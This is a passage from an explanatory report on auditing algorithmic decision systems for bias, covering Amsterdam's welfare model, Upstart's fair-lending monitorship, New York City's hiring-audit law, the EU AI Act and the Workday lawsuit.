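People who worked on the project replied that human selection is biased too. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

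This reply is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the model's bias, but not to the council, which could without contradiction oppose both the model and the investigations that caseworkers order. Stopping the pilot didn't resolve the council's objection either, because the investigations continued.

The city has done less about its caseworkers' bias than about the model's. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because every human being has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application. The letter also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by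 June 2025.

### The search for a fairer credit model at Upstart

Upstart, a US company whose models help banks decide on personal loans, let outsiders look for a fairer version of a model already in use. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

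In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for sex or age, and it had earlier reached the same conclusion about race. But Upstart's approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. This was below the monitor's limit of 90%, which is stricter than the 80% in the four-fifths rule. The monitor treated a ratio below that limit as a reason to search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups.

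The monitor's software retrained the model many times, using different subsets of the existing variables and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. It measured each version's error and its effect on each group. The monitor had a rule against recommending any version that created a substantial new gap for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing gap, or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Amsterdam had no such rule, but even this rule would have protected parents only if the city had included them among the groups it checked.

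Two alternatives stood out.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval rate of Black applicants relative to white ones | Higher | Higher, and at least 90% |

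The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting who would default, so its extra error seemed to be in predicting early repayment, which also reduces investors' profits. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor did not check whether Model 2 met the last part of the monitor's rule, on equal accuracy across groups. It advised Upstart to repeat the search at future updates.

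### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much less accurate an alternative model could be. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary by chance between sets of test loans, and accepted any alternative whose average error fell within that range, about 10 points either way. Upstart wanted an alternative to be at least as accurate as the existing model on the same loans.

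The two methods can disagree. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points on five batches of loans, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on every batch. The existing model averages 500, with a margin of about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 505. Upstart would reject the alternative because it does worse on every batch.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another. But a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that the lender's testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on the most accurate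 predictions possible because investors are highly sensitive to errors.

The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy lasts. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. Most of the loss of accuracy disappeared on new data, as the gain in fairness had in Amsterdam. But the monitor had used later loans to decide which variables to remove, which may have helped the alternative. The data also had the selective labels problem, since they covered only people Upstart had approved.

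The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the range shrinks as a company runs more tests. With 15 batches instead of five, the monitor's estimate fell from 10 points to about 5. A lender that tested more thoroughly could therefore reject more alternatives, even though they cost the business the same. Setting a limit in advance on lost profit or extra defaults would be better. Some lenders already set a fixed limit on lost accuracy, such as 5%.

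Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing, the correction that worked best on Adecco's data. However, it planned to use this method to reduce approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.8. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor had not verified this when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

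## Do legally required audits find bias?

Legally required audits do find gaps between groups, but the published results rarely show whether a particular employer's tool is biased. Upstart agreed to let a monitor examine its model, whereas New York City has required employers to commission audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers have collected 116 of these audits, and just over half include at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The law requires employers to publish such a ratio but not to act on it.

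### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

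The law can therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring tool. The first weights the score at 40%, and experience and an interview at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the interview at 40%, and the score and experience at 30% each, so it does not need one.

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

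The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratio compares selection rates. If the tool only scores them, the ratio compares "scoring rates", meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

The median score can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

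The law also leaves out age and disability, sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to correct a gap. The audit doesn't have to cover the steps before and after the tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that a ranking doesn't show who received a job offer, and that the law doesn't say how recent the data must be or whether they must come from New York. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, along with a fuller auditing product.

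Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but it can remove some groups almost entirely. In the 2020 census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite, people of two or more races made up 3.4% of New Yorkers (1.8% women and 1.6% men). If applicants resembled the city's population, an auditor could omit both the women and the men from results that combine race and sex. The auditor could also omit Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, at 0.04% of the population, from every breakdown by race.

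### Why low publication is hard to interpret

Few employers publish an audit, but outsiders can't tell how many are legally required to. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

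An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool influences decisions too little for the law to cover it, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did.

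Only 26 employers answered the researchers' questions, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools but had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The researchers calculated that failing to publish costs at most $547,500 a year for one violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim. Auditors told a related research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

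Such choices could make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 50 of them find a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 with good results publish, but only 10 of the others do, readers will see low ratios in one audit out of six instead of one out of two. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts imply 98%.)

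### What the published audits report

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) published the most complete analysis, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

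In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of nine low ratios in 386, which is a share of ratios. If every audit reported 25 ratios and 53% of audits had exactly one low ratio, only about 2% of all ratios would be low.

The low ratios all involved race or combined groups, and none came from comparing women and men overall. These groups are often small enough for chance to produce a low ratio, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

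Some audits contained no evidence of how the tool treats real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few past decisions for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the scores came from a random-number generator, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The law defines the ratio relative to the most selected group, so it can never exceed 1, but 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1 because the auditors had compared a group with one that was not the most selected.

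Missing data on race or sex affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the selection rates by assuming, for each group in turn, that everyone with missing data belonged to it. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and another x applicants have missing data, the group's selection rate must lie between S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x).

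Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, giving a published ratio of 0.9. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 45/200 (if all of them were Black and rejected) to 145/200 (if all were Black and selected), and the ratio anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45. By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that it is extreme to assume all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

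Auditors could narrow the range simply by also reporting how many people with missing data the tool selected. If they reported that it had selected 50 of the 100 applicants of unknown race, the ratio in the example would have to lie between 0.6 and 1.27. The law requires auditors to state how many people have missing data, but not how many of them were selected.

### How pooling hides one employer's results

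Employers that use the same tool can combine their data in one audit. This helps an employer with too few applicants for a reliable comparison, but it can hide a serious gap at one company. Suppose ten employers use a tool, each with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine employers together | 4,500 of 9,000 | 4,500 of 9,000 | 1.00 |
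| Tenth employer | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| All ten employers | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,750 of 10,000 | 0.95 |

All ten employers can publish the ratio of 0.95, including the one where applicants from group B are half as likely to succeed. The overall ratio for Black applicants in the pymetrics records also hid larger gaps at individual positions.

Researchers disagree about how much data an employer must contribute to an audit. Wright and colleagues say the employer must add its own data to the pool, while Gerchick and colleagues say an audit may include very little of that data or none. An employer that has just bought a tool has no data to add, which may explain part of the disagreement. Readers of an audit report usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer. For example, reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to contain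 results from the same underlying analyses.

Employers could keep the advantages of pooling data by publishing their own ratio beside the pooled one. If an employer's own ratio was based on too few people to be reliable, the auditor could say so.

### What auditors say about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked within the new system, mostly in companies that offered audits or related services, between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but did not think it created an effective system of audits. Those who knew how the rules were drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. Written comments on the draft support this account. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", and industry groups asked it to keep them, which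 it did.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records, and some contracts prevented employers from sharing what the auditor needed. One auditor said they had to be "aggressive with the vendor". Others had clients who believed that a tool could not be biased if nobody had recorded applicants' race or sex.

The rules forbid auditors from guessing people's race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because half the US population is. If 80% of the applicants were men, every rate calculated this way would be meaningless.

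Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which records to analyse. One said of a client's data that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. The interviews can't show how often auditors do this. They took place in the law's first six months, and the people who agreed to talk may differ from the rest of the 42 who were invited.

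### What the state found when it checked enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. These concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and public posting, so they don't show that the tools were biased.

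The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools didn't reach the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also can't complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them.

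The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But an agency that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations would have little evidence either way. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that does not depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

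DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, as do Timko and Schmidt, but both sources come from firms that sell help with compliance. The department does now have a new commissioner, more staff and a division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of the department's recent initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service.

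### Other American rules

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that no broad national law on AI fills the gaps in the city's law. Bills in the New York State legislature would go further than the city's law. According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, they would cover tools even where human managers play the main part in the decision, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

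California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing employment discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. They don't require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test well, because a careless test would be a weak defence. By July 2026, state regulators were increasing their scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

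Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI used for important decisions, including hiring and lending. As first enacted, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. Before any of these duties applied, lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Employers should check the current text because the original is an unreliable guide to what the state now requires.

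Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Another in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In 2026, the department issued an opinion rejecting the hiring guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule.

These changes give employers less reason to fear that publishing a low ratio in a New York audit will lead to a federal investigation, which could make them more willing to publish. But employers also face less pressure to change anything when the ratio is low. They still have some reason to keep bad results secret, because private and state-law claims remain possible.

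### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover a wider range of decisions and continue to apply after a system's launch, but they mostly leave providers to check their own systems. The rules for hiring, credit scoring and welfare were due to apply from August 2026, but this year's amendments delayed them to December 2027. Some bans already apply. Emotion recognition in workplaces has been illegal since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons.

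Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people deployers will use the system on. A provider that trained a CV-sorting tool on German applications would therefore need to consider whether it works for applicants in Spain.

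After launch, the provider must collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its life. Deployers must monitor how it works, assign competent people to oversee it and warn the provider of serious risks. They must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. These duties could uncover problems like the one in Amsterdam, where the gaps changed once the city used its model on new applicants.

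Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without a notified body. Authorities can demand a provider's documents, order it to correct the system and fine it. But the Act sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups, and the draft standard prEN 18283 would leave the choice of limit to providers.

| | New York City's law | EU AI Act, for hiring tools |
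|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Employer | Provider, with some duties for the employer |
| Who checks the tool | Independent auditor | Provider |
| Characteristics | Sex, and race or ethnicity | Any on which EU law prohibits discrimination |
| Required measure | Impact ratio | None specified |
| After launch | New audit every year | Continuous monitoring |
| Published results by group | Yes | Not required |

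The EU's approach could prevent more harm because it requires providers to act on bias, not only report it. But it gives outsiders much less to examine. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random scores and missing data in New York because employers had to publish their results. Researchers will not be able to repeat that study in Europe unless providers choose to publish their results or authorities release them.

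The Act also has a gap for older systems. If a private company's tool is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore keep selling an old hiring tool without meeting the new requirements, although discrimination and data protection law would still apply.

### Is a weak law better than none?

Critics argue that a weak audit law gives people false confidence, and some published claims support this argument. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this firm reported that a tool had failed. Another report used only test data and marked every result green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced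 by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not state how many applicants were in each group.

An applicant who reads such a claim may be worse off than one who reads nothing, because she may not question a rejection. However, few applicants are likely to read one, since even the trained students in the 2023 study found the documents hard to find and to tell apart from other notices.

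Supporters see the law as a first attempt that later laws can improve. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed called it "the first pancake", which usually turns out badly but makes the next ones better. Another said the audits had given staff a single document about their company's AI system and a vocabulary for discussing it. The law also created work for auditors and produced the data researchers have used to criticise it. Without it, the public would have seen few of these 116 audits.

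Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had reacted to the law by giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the recruiters who took over.

The supporters' case is convincing only if lawmakers use what they have learned. The most useful change would be to base the audit requirement on what a tool does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, rather than on how much weight an employer claims to give the result. Employers could then no longer avoid an audit by changing a weight from 40% to 30%, and researchers could count how many employers had failed to publish one. Audits should also include the employer's own applicants and its real cut-off, and should be filed in a public register.

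Regulators could also check whether the figures are accurate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and repeat each audit with the developer and the auditor. If a regulator rechecked 5% of 400 audits a year, it would examine only 20 systems, but no employer would know in advance whether its own was among them.

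## Who should audit, and do audits change anything?

No kind of auditor combines full access to a system with financial independence and freedom to publish, so important systems need more than one kind. Audits have led organisations to correct or withdraw systems, but researchers have rarely checked whether those organisations then treated people more fairly.

### What each auditor can see and publish

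| Auditor | What it can usually see | Whom it depends on | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data, staff and unreleased versions | Its employer | What the employer approves |
| Paid outside firm | What the contract grants | The client, for this fee and the next | What the contract allows |
| Academics | Public systems, and company data if the company agrees | Funders, and companies for data | Nearly everything, apart from confidential or personal data |
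| Journalists | Public records, leaks and public systems | Sources, and officials who answer requests | What they can defend in court |
| Regulators and courts | What the law lets them demand | Budgets and political support | Findings, often without the evidence |
| Affected communities | Their own experience, decisions and data | Volunteers, grants and technical help | What their members agree to share |

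An internal team can stop a harmful system before launch, but the managers who receive its report also control its budget. A paid outside firm is more independent, but it may want the client's business next year. Academics and journalists can publish more freely, but they often have to request data from the organisation they are examining. In Amsterdam, for example, journalists had to rely on city officials to run their tests.

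Courts can order an organisation to open its system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a case in Buenos Aires, where two civil society groups challenged the constitutionality of a facial recognition system for finding fugitives. The law restricted the system to people on the fugitive list, but court-ordered examinations in 2022 showed that it had run searches on more than 15,000 others. The court declared the system unconstitutional. But legal powers achieve little if an agency rarely uses them, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows.

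Upstart's monitor avoided some of these weaknesses because the lender and its critics chose the monitor together and because the monitor published its disagreements with the lender. Few critics have enough influence to negotiate such a deal, so for routine audits a regulator could assign the auditor and charge providers a standard fee.

### Which questions can each level of access answer?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines two main kinds of access that auditors can have besides black-box access. With white-box (internal) access, auditors can inspect the numbers a model learned in training, follow its calculations and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, training data and details of how an organisation uses the system. Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the documents.

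| Question about a CV-screening tool | Access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a woman's name lower the score of a CV? | Black-box |
| Does the model work out an applicant's sex from other details and use it? | White-box |
| Why did the provider train the model on past hiring decisions? | Documents and developers |
| Do recruiters dismiss its recommendations of women more often? | Decision records and recruiters |

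Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. For example, a tool that uses 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and an auditor testing 1,000 a second would need about 35 years to try them all. If the tool just adds up points for each fact, an auditor with internal access can directly read how many points each fact is worth.

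Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing each part of a system separately. A chatbot's underlying model might produce answers that stereotype women, but a filter might block most of them. An auditor who sees only the filtered answers would not know that the stereotypes could reappear if a customer used the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. For example, a provider that knows auditors will change only the first names on applications could make its hiring tool ignore first names but keep penalizing applicants who attended a women's college. The test would then find no gap.

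Other researchers put more weight on what outsiders can learn. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. The paper says this access works with any type of model, shows how the system actually behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and call the black-box problem largely a myth, because auditors mostly need to know what happened to people.

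The case for giving fairness auditors access to data and documents is stronger than the case for showing them a model's internal calculations. Many of the failures that Casper and colleagues discuss, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, have little to do with unequal treatment. Auditors will usually learn more about unfairness from a welfare agency's decision records than from its model's weights. But the weights can help them explain a gap between groups once they have found one, and can help them find a rule that no test case triggered.

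Companies worry that deeper access will expose trade secrets. In 2021, during the drafting of the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run tests on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. They also want auditors to state in every report what access they had, so that readers can judge what a clean result means.

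### Who can stop publication?

The contract for an audit can matter more than who pays for it. The pymetrics data agreement, which Bommasani and colleagues print in full, left the researchers free to publish and gave the company no veto over their findings. The researchers had to show the company each paper 30 days before publication, and the company could remove only confidential information. It could delay publication for another 30 days to file a patent. If the findings were negative, it could start correcting the problem and have the paper describe its efforts.

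The agreement still gave pymetrics some power over the study. Either side could end it with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. The company could therefore have cut the analysis short, but it could not have suppressed results the researchers already had, because they would have kept their right to publish. The researchers also could not share the data and had to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end, so other researchers cannot recheck the results unless the company gives them access.

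The auditors of the Latin American child-welfare system had good access but no right to publish. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas, the auditing organisation that Galdon Clavell founded, delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. Six years later, the auditors published the main findings without naming the country, so parents in the region cannot tell from the paper whether it concerns their own children. The auditors do not know whether anyone followed their recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children.

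Eticas audited a national job-matching algorithm in the region in 2020 and 2021, and that report also remains unpublished. Its audit of Robot Laura, the hospital warning system, is public because the Inter-American Development Bank chose to publish it. Letting clients see the results before deciding whether to publish them can distort the public record, as with New York's hiring audits.

Medicine had a similar problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, which found that 57% reported a positive result before researchers had to register trials in advance and 8% did afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, but it makes unwelcome results harder to hide. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent audits and to put publication in the contract before anyone knows the findings. Eticas would gain business from such a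 rule, but its own unpublished reports are good evidence that the rule is needed.

An auditor who insists on publication may get no access. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage companies from sharing data voluntarily. They recommend that lawmakers consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

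### Audits led by communities

In a community-led audit, the people a system affects help choose what to examine, collect the evidence and decide how to use it. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, divide the work into nine steps. In the first six, auditors and community members:

1. choose a system
2. study its context
3. identify everyone involved
4. check what data they can legally obtain
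5. build alliances
6. design the method

Auditors collect and analyse data, then recommend changes. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise them to plan from the start for later action, such as a lawsuit.

Community members can obtain data that auditors cannot. Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If 200 drivers request their records from a delivery platform and donate them to an auditor, the auditor can compare their pay without the platform's cooperation. However, drivers with complaints may be more likely to take part, so the sample may exaggerate a problem.

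Eticas worked with Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, to audit RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Iridia identified people to interview, built trust with them and helped conduct the interviews. Prisoners were the least aware that the system existed. Prison staff said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its ratings. Testing only the software's inputs and outputs would have missed both problems.

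Eticas also audited Azul, a system that the insurer Zurich created in Spain. Azul scans a person's face through a webcam, estimates their age and body mass index, predicts whether they smoke, and then suggests a price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation for people with Down syndrome, recruited volunteers to donate data for the tests. For a study of ride-hailing prices, a Roma organisation supplied the locations of settlements that official records leave out.

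These cases show that communities can supply evidence and trust that outside experts lack. They are weaker evidence that such audits change systems, because Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not report that any company or authority changed anything as a result.

### How affected people define fairness

Luo and colleagues asked people without AI training to define fairness for a credit model. The researchers trained the model on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, with 20 facts about each person. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check, and participants saw whether the model met them.

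The 18 participants produced 47 criteria, an average of 2.6 each. Participants differed in three main ways from experts, who commonly apply a single measure to protected groups:

- **They looked beyond protected groups.** In 13 of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure unchanged, they applied it to characteristics the law does not protect. One participant wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a good rating as other creditworthy people.
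- **They cared about how the model reached its decision.** Eighteen criteria set rules for the information it could use. One participant wanted it to ignore sex, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone.
- **They combined requirements.** One accepted the model only if changing a person's sex never changed the result and women and men received good ratings equally often.

They also defined groups differently. Experts who use these records usually protect people under 25, but one participant wanted to protect those over 65 as well. Most participants tolerated at most a 20% deviation from perfect fairness on their own criteria.

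Some of these criteria would not prevent discrimination. In ten of them, participants wanted to remove certain facts from the training data, but the Dutch student-grant formula disadvantaged students with a migration background without using their origin. Auditors should therefore also ask what worries people and compare results between groups. Checking the rules about information also requires more than black-box access. An outsider could alter the telephone entry and see whether the rating changes, but could not tell whether an entry with no effect had been in the training data.

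The study is too small to show what borrowers in general want. The participants responded to advertisements from a university, and the model had never made a decision about them. Someone who has just been denied a home loan might set different priorities.

### Do organisations change their systems after an audit?

The best-known evidence that public audits lead to improvements comes from *Gender Shades*, which tested three face analysis systems and named the companies behind them as IBM, Microsoft and Face++. In 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named.

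| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved greatly, and in the second test they did better than Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that publicity helped. But the first audit had not tested Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too. The second audit also reused the same photographs, and a company could have tuned its system to similar ones. The results do not show whether people experienced fewer mistakes in daily life.

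A better audit result may not mean a better outcome for people. Suppose a hiring tool forwards 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and recruiters interview 15 of the men and 8 of the women. The provider then corrects the tool to forward 30 of each. If recruiters still interview 15 men and 8 women, the tool's impact ratio has risen from 0.67 to 1, but women's chances of an interview have not changed.

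The new label for the commercial health-care algorithm greatly reduced the measured bias, but the test did not count how many more Black patients received extra help. Withdrawing a system can leave people no better off, as when Amsterdam ended Smart Check but its caseworkers continued their investigations. The Dutch student-grant audit has a clearer link to people's lives because the government promised compensation.

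Organisations may also lack a reason to act. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe 13 assessments of AI projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. The project teams willingly shared documents, data and models, but a team that followed every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better access to funding.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can put more pressure on a company than an audit can, but it needs much of the same evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients, according to Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026).

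In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). By September, the plaintiffs were seeking a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

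Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response of 10 November. Workday asked the judge to reject the class action, which it says could cover millions of applicants, and to break up the group in the age claim. It argues that employers configure the software and make the decisions themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether the software discriminated.

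Workday also points out that applicants report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail and people who join such a lawsuit have probably had many rejections. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded before and after each employer switched the feature on, but it would require the missing data on age.

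Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who analysed the pymetrics records, told Dunham that the legal risk lies with the hiring company. Courts may also hold Workday responsible, but an employer that relies on a vendor's overall audit results could still face a claim about one of its own jobs.

### Can an audit legitimise an unjust system?

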